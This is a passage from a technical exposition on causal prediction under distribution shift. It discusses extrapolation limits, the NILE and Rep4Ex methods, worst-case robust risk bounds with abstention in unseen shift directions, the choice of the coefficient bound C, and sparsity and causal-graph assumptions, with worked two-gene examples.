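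The frameworks of Christiansen and colleagues and of Kühne and colleagues do not cover this case, because the first keeps the equations for H and Y fixed and the second assumes that no intervention acts on the response. Causal coefficients are a good choice when changes come through the covariates, but the analyst needs information from outside the training data to learn how changes arise in the hospitals or laboratories.

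### No extrapolation for an arbitrary curve

Suppose that every change is a well-behaved intervention on the covariates, and that the training data identify f at every covariate value seen in training. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization is still impossible if f can be any continuous function and the changes take the covariates outside their training range.

The construction starts with any predictor h and a region outside the training range that the covariates enter with some probability p in a new environment. A rival causal function equals f on the training range and lies a fixed height above h in the chosen region, with a continuous curve joining the two parts. The rival gives the same training data as f, but if the rival is the true function, h is wrong by that height whenever the covariates enter the region. Increasing the height makes the error arbitrarily large.

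A fairly small height is enough to make the error large. If half of the new data fall in the region and ξ has variance 1, a rival 15.7 units above the prediction makes the error of h exceed the lowest possible error by at least 100.

The distinction between strength and direction is less useful here than in the linear model. A shift three times as strong as any in training lies in S, but it may take the covariates out of their training range, where an unrestricted f could take any value. A new combination of covariates can also be outside that range. If training contained hot humid days and cool dry ones, a hot dry day can be outside it even though its temperature and its humidity have both occurred.

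Conversely, a wide range does not make up for missing shifts. In the two-gene example, the natural variation of gene 2 did not reveal the gene's causal effect, no matter how wide that variation was.

Identifying a curve also takes more environments than identifying a line. If f has k unknown parameters, linear instrumental variable theory requires at least k instruments. Using the environment label as an instrument gives only one equation per environment, which sets the average residual in that environment to zero. So two environments can determine an intercept and a slope for a single covariate, but not a curvature as well.

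When covariates are Gaussian, every value is possible in principle, so the impossibility proof does not apply. This helps little in practice, because any finite sample lies in a bounded region, and predicting beyond that region requires assuming how the curve continues.

### An anchor at a new setting

A similar problem arises when the relation between X and Y is linear but the effect of the anchor on X is not. Suppose the anchor is the concentration of a compound added to cells. Training used concentrations up to 1, and the next experiment will use 2. If the effect g can be any continuous function, it may level off after 1, or the cells may react much more strongly past some threshold.

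Christiansen and colleagues turn this into a proof. They keep the linear causal function and the training values of g, and let g equal n for one covariate at the new setting. If a predictor's weight on that covariate differs from the causal coefficient, its error grows like n² times the squared difference. Every predictor other than the causal function can therefore have arbitrarily large error. The causal function's error is constant, but under hidden confounding it is not the minimax choice. For any fixed g, adjusting it slightly towards the confounded fit lowers its worst-case error. So no single predictor is close to the best for every possible g.

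With the noise terms from the one-covariate example, the weight 1.29 has an error of 4.35 if the new concentration shifts X by 2 and an error of 36.67 if it shifts X by 20. The causal weight has an error of 5 in both cases.

This uncertainty is easier to reduce than uncertainty about a causal coefficient. The average of X at the new concentration is the value of g there, so an analyst can find the shift by measuring the covariates of some treated cells, without measuring their responses. An analyst who cannot wait for those measurements has to assume a shape for g.

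A categorical anchor, such as a hospital's name, allows no such assumption about shape. A new hospital does not lie between two others or beyond them, so continuity gives no information about it. Setting the anchor to an unseen category can move the covariates outside their training range, and generalization can then fail for the reason already given. The problem is much easier if the test data come only from categories that occurred in training, perhaps in new proportions, because the test distribution is then a mixture of those already observed. In that case, generalization does not require identifying f.

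### Linearity is an assumption about strength

The guarantee against stronger shifts thus depends on an assumption, linearity, just as any guarantee against new directions depends on one.

Suppose that shifts of size s = 0, 1 and 2 change the mean response by 0, 2 and 4. The line 2s and the curve 2s + s(s − 1)(s − 2) both fit these numbers exactly. For a shift of 3, the line predicts 6 and the curve predicts 12. For a shift of 5, they predict 10 and 70.

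The assumption about shift strength is easier to check than the one about new directions. An environment with a shift of 1.5 would distinguish this curve from the line, and good agreement at many intermediate strengths makes a sharp bend just beyond the last one less plausible. No comparable check is available for a direction absent from training. A modest extrapolation in strength is therefore easier to defend than any extrapolation to a new direction, though neither follows from the data alone.

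### Choosing a family of curves

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that f belongs to a family whose members are determined everywhere by their values on the training range. Lines, quadratic curves and other weighted sums of known functions have this property if those functions are linearly independent on the training range. Under this assumption, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the training distribution admits generalization to every well-behaved set of interventions on the covariates, provided that the data identify f on the training range. The test distribution can be arbitrarily far from the training distribution.

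A more flexible family is less likely to be wrong, but with finite data its predictions outside the training range are less precise. Suppose an analyst estimates f at 0, 0.5 and 1, each time with an independent error of standard deviation 0.1. A fitted line has a standard error of 0.22 at 2. A quadratic curve through the same three estimates has a standard error of 1.04 at 2 and 3.0 at 3.

A compromise is to allow any smooth curve inside the training range and assume it continues in a straight line outside. The method NILE (nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator), also by Christiansen and colleagues, does this for one covariate and one anchor.

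1. Take the smallest and largest observed values of X as the ends of the range, and represent f between them by a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.
2. Transform the anchor with a second set of spline functions, which gives as many instruments as the curve has parameters.
3. Choose the curve that minimizes the squared residuals, plus λ times the part of the residuals that the anchor can predict, plus a penalty on curvature.
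4. Set λ to the smallest value at which a test at the 5 percent level no longer detects a relation between the residuals and the anchor.
5. Extend the curve beyond both ends along its tangents.

The rule for λ adapts an idea for linear models from *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021). The rule moves the estimate away from ordinary regression only as far as the evidence of confounding requires. In simulations without confounding, the average λ was 0.015, so NILE was almost the same as ordinary regression. With the two stronger levels of confounding, the average rose to 2.412 and 5.136.

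The simulations used 200 observations per sample and 100 randomly drawn causal functions per setting. An existing nonparametric method for instrumental variables was slightly more accurate than NILE inside the training range but much less accurate far outside it. The true functions continued in straight lines outside that range, which favoured NILE. A further experiment gave the functions a random curvature of up to 4 outside the central 90 percent of the training values. NILE's error grew with the curvature, but NILE still did better than the existing method.

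The error can grow large. If the true curvature is 4, a tangent is off by 2 at a distance of 1. This adds 4 to the squared error, while the noise variance in these simulations is only 0.043.

### Moving linearity to the anchor

*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes linearity in how the anchor moves some hidden features. Its approach, Rep4Ex, also assumes that the observed data are a nonlinear transformation of these features, as an image is of the positions of the objects in it. The response can depend on the features nonlinearly.

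Extrapolation to new anchor values is possible because the features also vary randomly around the values set by the anchor, and this variation can reach any value. Every feature value that a new anchor setting produces can therefore occur in training, if only rarely. The anchor's linear effect determines how common each value becomes at the new setting. To recover the features, Rep4Ex trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and requires the compressed features to depend linearly on the anchor.

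The rare values limit what this can achieve in practice. If a single feature equals the anchor plus standard normal noise, and the anchor is uniform between −1 and 1 in training, only about 4 in 1,000 training values of the feature are above 3. When the anchor is 3, half of the new values are. The assumption of a linear anchor effect also excludes the kind of threshold that made the concentration example impossible.

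### Limiting the slope

An analyst who does not want to choose a shape for f can still obtain a bound by limiting how steep f can be. Suppose its slope never exceeds K in absolute value and every new covariate value lies within δ of the training range. Two such functions that agree on the training range can then differ by at most 2δK at any new value, because each can move at most δK from their common value at the edge of the range.

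Suppose the set contains at least one confounding-removing change and the data identify f on the training range. For any predictor that agrees with f on that range and obeys the slope limit, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the worst error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

4δ²K² + 4δK√Var ξ

The first term is the square of the largest possible gap, 2δK. The second accounts for possible correlation between the gap and ξ, and it disappears if all the changes remove the confounding. With K = 1 and Var ξ = 1, the bound is 0.44 at δ = 0.1, 1 + 2 = 3 at δ = 0.5, and 24 at δ = 2. If all the changes preserve the confounding, the bound for the minimax predictor is looser, 12δ²K² + 32δK√Var ξ, which gives 19 at δ = 0.5.

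These bounds hold for any continuation within the slope limit, so a careful choice of continuation can give a tighter one. With one covariate, holding the prediction constant beyond each end of the range keeps it within δK of the true function. The same calculation then gives a bound of δ²K² + 2δK√Var ξ, or 1.25 instead of 3. Boosted decision trees hold their predictions constant automatically, which is cautious when f may either rise or fall beyond the range but a poor choice if f keeps rising.

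K has to come from chemistry, physiology or some other knowledge of the system, because a curve that was nearly flat throughout the training data may become steep just outside them. The bound is only as reliable as that knowledge, and it grows with the distance from the training range.

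## Bounding the unknown effect and deciding when to ignore a direction

A limit on the steepness of an unknown curve gives a finite error bound outside the training range. A limit on the size of the causal coefficients does the same for shifts in a new direction. Kostin and colleagues assume that the coefficient vector β* has a Euclidean length of at most C, which the analyst chooses before fitting anything. This assumption is weak because it neither identifies β* nor determines whether a shift in a new direction raises the response, lowers it or has no effect.

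### A finite worst case

The training data determine β^S, the part of β* that lies in the training span S. The unknown part δ is perpendicular to it, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of β*. If double bars denote length, δ can be no longer than

C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²)

In the two-gene example, the training data fix the causal coefficient of gene 1 at 1 but do not determine α, the coefficient of gene 2. With C = √5, C_ker is 2, and α can be anything from −2 to 2.

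The worst-case robust risk, defined earlier as a predictor's largest robust risk under any model that fits the training data, is now finite. (The abstract of the 2024 conference version by Kostin and colleagues calls it the identifiable robust risk.) Write the robustness set's matrix as γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ, as before, where the columns of R are the new directions. Theorem 3.1 of Kostin and colleagues states that a predictor with weights β has a worst-case robust risk of

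R₀(β) + γ(β^S − β)·M_seen(β^S − β) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)²

The first two terms are the error in the reference environment and the added error from known shifts, which are the same for every candidate model.

The third term accounts for new shifts. For a single candidate model, it equals γ′ times the squared length of Rᵀ(δ − β). It is largest when δ has its full length C_ker, lies entirely in the new directions and points opposite to the predictor's weights there, so that the two lengths add. If the predictor has no weight in the new directions, the maximum is γ′C_ker², because the response can still move.

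For the two genes, a predictor with weight 1 on X1 and weight b on X2 has a worst-case robust risk of

(1 − b)² + γ′(2 + |b|)² + Var ζ

### When unseen shifts are large

Suppose γ′ = 4, so a new experiment can move gene 2 by up to 2 units, twice the standard deviation of its ordinary variation. Setting b = 0 gives 1 + 4 × 2² = 17, plus Var ζ. OLS has b = 1, which gives 0 + 4 × 3² = 36, plus Var ζ. Anchor regression gives the same value as OLS at every γ, because X1 + X2 is the best fit in every training environment and penalizing differences between environments doesn't change that fit.

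When γ′ is at least 1/2, no weight b does better than 0. As b rises from 0, the term (1 − b)² falls at a rate of 2 per unit, while the term for new shifts rises at a rate of 4γ′, which is at least as fast. A negative b makes both terms larger. The best predictor therefore abstains in the direction of gene 2, meaning it gives that direction zero weight.

The weight reaches exactly zero because the third term includes 2γ′C_ker|b|, which increases at a constant rate as b moves away from zero. A penalty on b² alone would shrink the weight but not make it exactly zero.

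Kostin and colleagues prove that the best predictor abstains in all the new directions whenever γ′ is at least

(κ + 1)‖RRᵀc^S‖ / C_ker

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the covariance matrix of η, and c^S is the vector of covariances between η and the residual in the candidate model with δ = 0. If both genes have an ordinary variance of 1, κ is 1 and the covariance for gene 2 is also 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 1, while the exact threshold is 1/2. Abstention is guaranteed above the formula's threshold but can also occur below it, so minimizing the risk directly is better than relying on the formula.

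Above the threshold, the lowest achievable risk is γ′C_ker² plus the lowest robust risk for known shifts among predictors that abstain. Abstaining limits the error from unseen shifts to the part caused by the response's own dependence on the unseen directions, but that part still grows in proportion to γ′. Stronger known shifts raise the lowest achievable risk much less, and it levels off as γ grows.

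A predictor can abstain in a direction without dropping a covariate. Suppose it uses two genes, and the training shifts raised one and lowered the other by the same amount, but a new shift might raise both equally. A predictor that abstains in the new direction gives the genes equal and opposite weights, so it uses only the difference between them.

Even when abstaining means dropping a covariate, the others can partly replace it. Suppose the ordinary variations of the two genes have a correlation of 0.5, and known shifts of gene 1 have a mean square of up to 1. The abstaining predictor then gives gene 1 a weight of 1.25 instead of 1, which lowers the part of its risk that does not depend on γ′ from 1 + Var ζ to 0.875 + Var ζ. As the known shifts grow stronger, that part rises towards 1 + Var ζ but never exceeds it.

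### Abstaining is not better under every model

For a shift of exactly 2 units, the expected squared errors minus Var ζ are as follows.

| Weight on X2 | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (abstain) | 17 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 1 (OLS, anchor regression) | 36 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

OLS does better than abstaining whenever α is above 3/8. Abstaining has the lower maximum only because α could be negative. In that case gene 2 would lower the response, and hidden confounding would have to make the two rise together in the training data.

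If the biologists know from biochemistry that gene 2 cannot lower the response, α lies between 0 and 2. The best weight is then 1, and its worst error is 4 + Var ζ, far below 17 + Var ζ. A bound on the length of δ treats all directions alike, so it does not include this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows the sign of an effect should compute the worst case over the smaller set of models instead of applying the formula of Theorem 3.1 unchanged.

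### When unseen shifts are small

Below the threshold, setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives

b = (1 − 2γ′)/(1 + γ′)

and a lowest risk of 9γ′/(1 + γ′) + Var ζ. At γ′ = 0.1, where gene 2 can move by about a third of a unit, the best weight is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. Its risk is 0.27² + 0.1 × 2.73², or 0.82, plus Var ζ. OLS gives 0.1 × 3² = 0.90, and abstaining gives 1 + 0.1 × 2² = 1.40.

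| γ′ | Best weight on X2 | Lowest risk | OLS, anchor regression | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 36 | 17 |

(All the risks omit Var ζ.) If the only options were the training fit and abstaining, the better choice would switch at γ′ = 0.2. A partial weight does better than both on either side of that point, until γ′ reaches 0.5.

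### How far anchor regression and OLS fall short

Corollary 3.2 of Kostin and colleagues compares anchor regression and OLS with the best achievable risk, for known shifts bounded as in anchor regression plus new shifts of squared strength up to γ′. Let w be the length of a predictor's weights along the new directions. Neither method takes new shifts into account, so w does not depend on γ′, and the worst-case robust risk of each is

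γ′(C_ker + w)² + a part that does not depend on γ′

For large γ′, the best achievable risk grows only as γ′C_ker². In the two-gene example, w is 1, so each unit increase in γ′ raises the risk of both methods by 9, while it raises the abstaining predictor's risk by 4.

As γ′ approaches zero, anchor regression with the right γ becomes optimal. As γ′ increases from zero, the lowest achievable risk initially rises at a rate of (C_ker + w)², where w is the length of anchor regression's weights along the new directions. For the two genes, anchor regression's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by 0.08 at γ′ = 0.1 and by 0.0009 at γ′ = 0.01. Kostin and colleagues prove the corresponding results for DRIG. Users of either method therefore have little reason to change it if they expect only slight movement in new directions.

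When all the test shifts are new, γ is zero, and the corollary gives OLS and anchor regression the same growth rate in γ′. Using the training environments to find stable relations then has no advantage over pooling the data. The equality is exact if the ordinary variation inside S is uncorrelated with the variation outside it. Suppose instead that the two genes have a correlation of 0.5, the mean square of the training shifts is 1, and hidden confounding gives η1 a covariance of 0.5 with ζ. Anchor regression at γ = 0 then gives gene 2 a weight of 0.67 and OLS gives it 0.86, so their growth rates are 7.1 and 8.2, both still well above 4.

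The advantage of abstaining also depends on C_ker. For large γ′, the ratio of the two growth rates is (1 + w/C_ker)². With w = 1, the ratio is 9 when C_ker is 0.5, 2.25 when C_ker is 2, and 1.21 when C_ker is 10. If the unknown effect could be very large, every predictor has a poor guarantee, and abstaining improves that guarantee by only a small proportion.

### Fitting the predictor to finite data

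Kostin and colleagues give a procedure that needs data from several environments, the strengths γ and γ′, a matrix of possible test shifts, and C.

1. Estimate S from the differences in means and covariances, and take the directions perpendicular to it as the unseen ones.
2. Estimate β^S by fitting anchor regression with a very large γ and projecting its weights onto S. If the environments also differ in their variances, use DRIG.
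3. Split the possible test shifts into a part inside S, which gives M_seen, and a part outside it, which gives R. Without information about future shifts, M_seen can be the weighted average of the training shifts.
4. Compute C_ker from C and the estimate of β^S.
5. Find the weights that minimize the average squared error in the reference environment plus the two penalties from Theorem 3.1. The minimum itself is the estimated guarantee.

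If no combination of the covariates is constant in the reference environment, the function in step 5 is strongly convex and so has a single minimum. Kostin and colleagues prove that the fitted weights converge to the best ones as the sample grows, if the estimates of M_seen, R and β^S converge too. They treat C, γ and γ′ as given, so more data bring the analyst closer to the best predictor for the chosen C but don't help determine whether C is large enough.

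The paper's appendix has two mistakes that affect anyone implementing the procedure. One formula has C where it needs C², which would make C_ker 1.11 instead of 2 in the two-gene example. Another adds up the squared errors in the reference environment instead of averaging them. With 10,000 reference cells, this would make both penalties 10,000 times too weak.

Sampling error also tends to make C_ker too small, because noise lengthens the estimate of β^S on average. If S has ten dimensions and the estimated coefficient along each has a standard error of 0.3, the estimated squared length is too large by 0.9 on average. With C² = 5 and a true squared length of 1, that error makes C_ker about 1.76 instead of 2. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance from the squared length would correct most of this.

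In a simulation, Kostin and colleagues used 15 covariates and seven environments, six of them with shifted means, so S had six dimensions. They kept the part of the causal vector inside S. To make the part outside S as harmful as possible, they turned it against the weights that confounding produces. The test shifts included two new directions. Every method's error rose linearly with γ′, but the errors of OLS and anchor regression rose much faster than that of the new predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum. This is good evidence that the estimation works, but it doesn't test the choice of C, because the simulation fixed the length of the causal vector at 10 and gave the method the correct γ′.

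### Choosing C

The training data give a lower bound on C, since β* cannot be shorter than β^S. If the estimated length of β^S exceeds C by more than sampling error allows, C is too small. In the two-gene example, this check rules out any C below 1, but a C of 1.1 would pass even if α were 2.

The meaning of C depends on the units of the covariates. If gene 2 is recorded in units half as large, its coefficient halves, so the same C allows an effect twice as strong. A single bound on the whole vector makes sense if a coefficient of 1 is about equally plausible for every covariate. Analysts often divide each covariate by its standard deviation in the reference environment to get closer to this, but they must do so before computing S and R, because rescaling changes which directions are perpendicular.

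The effects that the data reveal can help bound the unknown effect. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, take this approach to the bias from unmeasured confounders in an estimated treatment effect. They assume that unmeasured confounding is at most Γ times a measure of the confounding from observed covariates. The analogous assumption here is that C_ker is at most Γ times the length of β^S. With Γ = 2, this gives C_ker = 2 for the two genes.

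The number of dimensions affects what counts as a moderate Γ. If S has two dimensions, 20 directions lie outside it, and the effect is equally strong in all 22, then δ is about 3.2 times as long as β^S. Setting Γ to 1 would therefore assume that the unseen effects are much weaker than the seen ones. If the new shifts can move only one of the 20 directions, the theorem's worst case puts the whole length of δ into that one, which may be far too pessimistic. In that case, it is more sensible to replace C_ker with a bound on the coefficient along that direction alone.

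McClean and colleagues warn that an analyst can abuse such a comparison by picking the yardstick that makes a result look robust. They also stress that the yardstick is an estimate. If the estimated length of β^S is 1 but its upper confidence limit is 1.4, then Γ = 2 allows a C_ker of up to 2.8. At γ′ = 4, this raises the abstaining predictor's guarantee from 17 + Var ζ to 32 + Var ζ.

A yardstick cannot prove that C is large enough. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) describes leaving out observed covariates, one group at a time, as a natural way to judge which values are plausible. But *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that values obtained this way do not bound the real confounder unless one also assumes that it resembles the observed covariates. The same problem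 applies to shift directions, because those seen in training may not be typical of the rest. For example, biologists often choose which genes to suppress first based on what they already suspect.

With many covariates, *Causal Regularization* (2019) estimates the length of the causal vector from the data, under the further assumption that the causal and confounding influences point in random directions. Confounding then tends to push the regression weights towards combinations of covariates that vary little, while the causal effects do not, so how far the fitted weights lean towards these combinations indicates how much of their length comes from confounding. This replaces a guess about C with an assumption about random directions, which may be no easier to defend. The result also depends on whether the analyst first rescales the covariates, which the paper calls a problematic decision.

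### Choosing the bound on test shifts

The biologists may know which gene the next experiment will suppress, and therefore which direction R should contain. If they don't, R has to cover every direction perpendicular to S, and the predictor then uses only directions inside S when γ′ is large.

If covariates from the new environment are available, Kostin and colleagues propose using the matrix of their average squares and products as the bound. This is safe but looser than necessary, because the matrix also includes the covariates' ordinary variation. If gene 2 has shifted by 2 units, the mean square of X2 is 5, but the shift contributes only 4 of that. Subtracting the mean squares of the reference environment lowers the abstaining predictor's guarantee from 21 + Var ζ to 17 + Var ζ.

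Once the predictor abstains, its guarantee depends on γ′ and C_ker only through γ′C_ker². This is the square of the largest change that a new shift could cause in the mean response, which is the largest possible shift times the largest possible coefficient. In the example, that change is 2 × 2 = 4 units, and its square makes up 16 of the 17. An expert may find it easier to limit this change than to limit a coefficient. If the activity of the response gene cannot plausibly change by more than 5 units, the guarantee is 1 + 25 = 26, plus Var ζ, and C and γ′ need not be chosen separately. McClean and colleagues note that early work on bounding treatment effects relied on limits of this kind, which follow from the range of the outcome.

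### What a wrong guess costs

The stated error bound is only as reliable as the guessed C it rests on. At γ′ = 4, analysts who set C_ker to 0.5, 2 and 10 would all abstain and use the same predictor, but they would state bounds of 2, 17 and 401, plus Var ζ. If α is actually −2 and gene 2 moves by 2 units, the error is 17 + Var ζ for all of them, so the first analyst's guarantee is false.

The choice of predictor is less sensitive to the guess. The weights of the abstaining predictor contain neither C nor γ′, so a wrong value of either does no harm to the predictor as long as it leads to abstention. Suppose that γ′ is 1 and an analyst sets C_ker to 0.5 when it should be 2. The analyst uses a weight of 0.25 and announces a bound of 1.125. The actual worst error is 5.625, five times the bound, but it is only slightly above the 5 that abstaining would have achieved. (All three figures omit Var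 ζ.)

If C is too large, the predictor is too cautious. With C_ker = 10, the analyst abstains even at γ′ = 0.1 and reports a bound of 11. If α is at most 2 in size, the worst error is 1.40, compared with an achievable 0.82. In this example, an excessive C raises the worst error by at most 1, the amount by which gene 2 improves prediction in ordinary conditions. The loss is larger when a covariate carries most of the information about the response.

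In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) discusses the same tension in economics. His law of decreasing credibility holds that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Picking a small C because it gives an attractive bound would be what he calls wishful extrapolation, which relies on untenable assumptions. He also recalls that in 1954 three statisticians proposed reporting the largest error that missing survey answers could cause. One of them, William Cochran, later played the idea down because the values were too large to be useful. Manski himself thinks a wide bound accurately shows how little the data and the credible assumptions establish.

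An analyst can follow this advice by reporting the guarantee for a range of values of C. For the abstaining predictor at γ′ = 4, the bound is 1 + 4C_ker² + Var ζ. If the biologists can tolerate an error of 5 + Var ζ, the predictor is acceptable as long as the coefficient of gene 2 is between −1 and 1. People who disagree about C can all accept that statement, and the biologists can see from it what they would need to find out about gene 2.

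The decision to abstain depends on the criterion as well as on C. Manski favours minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best choice available to someone who knew the truth. For the two genes, the shortfall is the predictor's robust risk minus the lowest robust risk achievable with knowledge of α. The weight on gene 2 that minimizes the largest shortfall is 1/(1 + γ′), whatever the value of C, which gives 0.2 at γ′ = 4. The largest shortfall at this weight is 12.8, compared with 16.2 for abstaining, but the worst error is 20 + Var ζ instead of 17 + Var ζ. An analyst who must promise a maximum error should therefore abstain, while one who wants to avoid discarding a useful covariate has a reason to keep a small weight on gene 2.

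## Assumptions that settle the effect of a new direction

With only a bound on the length of the causal vector, α (the effect of gene 2 in the two-gene example) can be anywhere between −2 and 2. Biologists who accept a stronger assumption can narrow α to one value and predict what a shift of gene 2 will do, but if the assumption is wrong, their prediction will be wrong despite its precision.

### No hidden confounding

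In the linear model, OLS recovers β* if there is no hidden confounding and the response does not influence the covariates. This holds in every direction in which the covariates vary, even directions that no environment shifted. Under these assumptions, α must be 1 for the two genes.

The assumption is also useful without linearity. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the basic case, covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the covariates changes. The expected loss at each covariate value is the same in every environment, so an analyst can average these losses over the new covariate distribution to get the new error before seeing any new responses. Without linearity, this works only for covariate values that occur in training.

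Training data can contradict the assumption. The shifts determine β^S, the part of the causal vector inside S, whether or not there is confounding, so under the assumption the reference fit must agree with β^S along S. In the one-covariate example, the reference fit is 2.5 but the shifts give a causal coefficient of 2, which rules out the assumption. For the two genes, both calculations give gene 1 a weight of 1 under every α, so the check passes. It would pass even if confounding accounted for the whole association between gene 2 and the response, because it detects bias only along the directions of the training shifts.

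Knowing how the covariates came to vary provides better evidence. If an experimenter sets the dose of a compound at random in each dish, the variation in dose shows the compound's effect as well as a separate experiment would. If the stage of the division cycle is the only common cause of gene 2 and the response, measuring that stage and adding it to the regression removes the confounding. Neither argument applies to the ordinary variation of genes in undisturbed cells, where many common causes are possible.

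A small violation adds little error when the shift is weak, but the error grows quickly as the shift gets stronger. If α is 0.8 and confounding accounts for the other 0.2, the predictor X1 + X2 has an excess error of 0.04t² when gene 2 shifts by t. This error is 0.16 for a shift of 2 and 4 for a shift of 10.

### Few nonzero causal coefficients

An analyst may expect only a few of the measured covariates to influence the response directly. Every vector of causal coefficients that fits the training data has the form β* + δ, with δ perpendicular to S, so the analyst can choose the vector with the fewest nonzero entries.

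Suppose there are three covariates and two training environments, whose shifts of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) change the mean response by 2 and 0, respectively. The coefficients that fit are (2 − k, −k, k) for any number k. Setting k to 0 gives (2, 0, 0), and every other k gives at least two nonzero entries. The new shift (0, 0, 1) lies outside S and changes the mean response by k, so the sparsest solution, (2, 0, 0), predicts no change.

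Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) prove exactly when this choice is right in *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*. Let s be the largest number of nonzero causal coefficients the analyst allows. The sparsest solution equals β* for every β* with at most s nonzero entries if and only if no nonzero vector perpendicular to S has 2s or fewer nonzero entries. The bound is 2s because two candidates with s nonzero entries each can differ in up to 2s places. In the example, the perpendicular vectors are multiples of (1, 1, −1), which has three nonzero entries, so the condition holds for s = 1.

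The condition requires at least 2s shift directions. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, need fewer because they exclude coefficients that happen to cancel. Under that assumption, s + 1 directions are enough if the training shifts move all the covariates in unrelated proportions. With 100 covariates and five causes, that is six directions, compared with ten to cover every sparse vector and 100 without assuming sparsity.

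The number of directions can be smaller than the number of environments, though. Pfister and Peters give an example in which four instruments all influence four causes, but only through three other variables. The shifts of the causes then span only three dimensions, so the data do not identify the four coefficients.

Assuming sparsity does not settle the effect of gene 2 in the two-gene example. No training environment moved gene 2, so the vector (0, 1) is perpendicular to S and has a single nonzero entry, which violates the condition for every s. The sparsest solution has α = 0 whatever the true effect of gene 2 is. Sparsity can settle the effect of a new combination of covariates only if each of those covariates moved in training.

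The data can support the assumption when there are more shift directions than causes. Suppose two of 100 covariates account for the mean response under ten independent shifts. Their two coefficients then satisfy ten equations, though two would be enough to determine them. Even with 4,950 pairs to try, it would be surprising if a pair satisfied the other eight equations by chance.

The assumption can fail when effects cancel exactly. If the true coefficients in the example are (0, −2, 2), the second and third covariates offset each other in the second environment, and the sparsest solution misses the effect of the new shift by 2. In biology, many small effects are probably the more common problem. If a method sets 20 coefficients of 0.1 to zero and a new experiment raises all 20 covariates by one unit, the response rises by 2 more than predicted, which adds 4 to the squared error.

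The method in the paper by Schur and colleagues also works when the covariates and the response are measured in different cells. Biologists may have to measure a response such as growth in separate cells, because measuring gene activity often destroys the cell. The method needs only the averages within each experiment to estimate the coefficients. But with few cells per experiment, noise in the covariate averages shrinks the estimates towards zero, and adding more experiments of the same size does not fix this. To avoid this, their estimator splits the cells into groups and multiplies averages from different groups, whose errors are independent and so cancel on average.

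### A known causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences directly, and a two-headed arrow between variables with a hidden common cause. For the two genes, α must be 0 if the graph has no arrow from gene 2 to the response, and 1 if it has that arrow but no hidden common cause. If the graph has both the arrow and a hidden common cause, α is as uncertain as before.

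Jalaldoust and colleagues mark the mechanisms in the graph that may differ between the training environments and the target, and assume that all the others are the same. For variables with finitely many values, they prove that optimizing over all models that match the graph and the training data gives a tight upper bound on a predictor's error in the target. The bound can be informative even when the data do not identify the error.

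In one example, the response Y is the parity of ten binary causes (whether the number of ones is odd), but a hidden factor reverses it 20 percent of the time. A variable W usually copies the hidden factor. A variable Z copies Y 90 percent of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms behind the ten causes and W may change, but those behind Y and Z are fixed.

| Predictor uses | Error in the two training environments | Error in one target | Largest possible error |
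|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1%, 4% | 49% | 100% |
| The ten causes | 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3%, 5% | 4% | 10% |

The last column follows from the equations. W may become the exact opposite of the hidden factor, which makes the first predictor wrong every time. Z can be wrong only when it copies W, which happens 10 percent of the time. The best guarantee therefore comes from Z, an effect of the response, but an analyst without the graph would have no reason to trust Z over W.

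For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search for the worst target by gradient ascent. In this example, the search found worst errors of about 90 percent for the first predictor and 5 percent for Z, both below the true maxima. A search that stops too early gives a figure that can be mistaken for an upper bound but is too low.

They also tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was at least five. The digit's colour agreed with the label 90 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, but could have any relation to the label in the target environment. The estimated worst-case error was 95 percent for standard training, 90 percent for group DRO, and 65 percent for invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with a stable relation to the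 label. Their own method reached 25 percent, the same as a classifier given only grey images. They point out that the comparison is uneven because only their method had the graph.

These bounds depend partly on the response being binary, since an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. If the response is numerical and the graph does not determine α, the worst case is still infinite.

Tests of independence can refute some graphs, but they cannot show whether gene 2 acts on the response or only shares a hidden cause with it. Determining that requires laboratory knowledge. Even for a well-understood system, the graph may be wrong, as the light-tunnel data showed when they contradicted a published graph.

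### A shared response mechanism with a hidden cause

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, keep the hidden common cause and assume only that the mechanism of the response stays the same. Their example is a panel of people whose values influence both which moral questions they choose to answer and what they answer.

Suppose 80 percent of the people who answer a question care mainly about outcomes. Of these, 90 percent say yes, compared with 20 percent of the others, so 76 percent say yes overall. In a new panel where only 30 percent care mainly about outcomes, the share falls to 41 percent. But the training data contain only the overall figure of 76 percent, which fits equally well with a population in which everyone says yes with probability 0.76. In that case, the expected share in the new panel would still be 76 percent.

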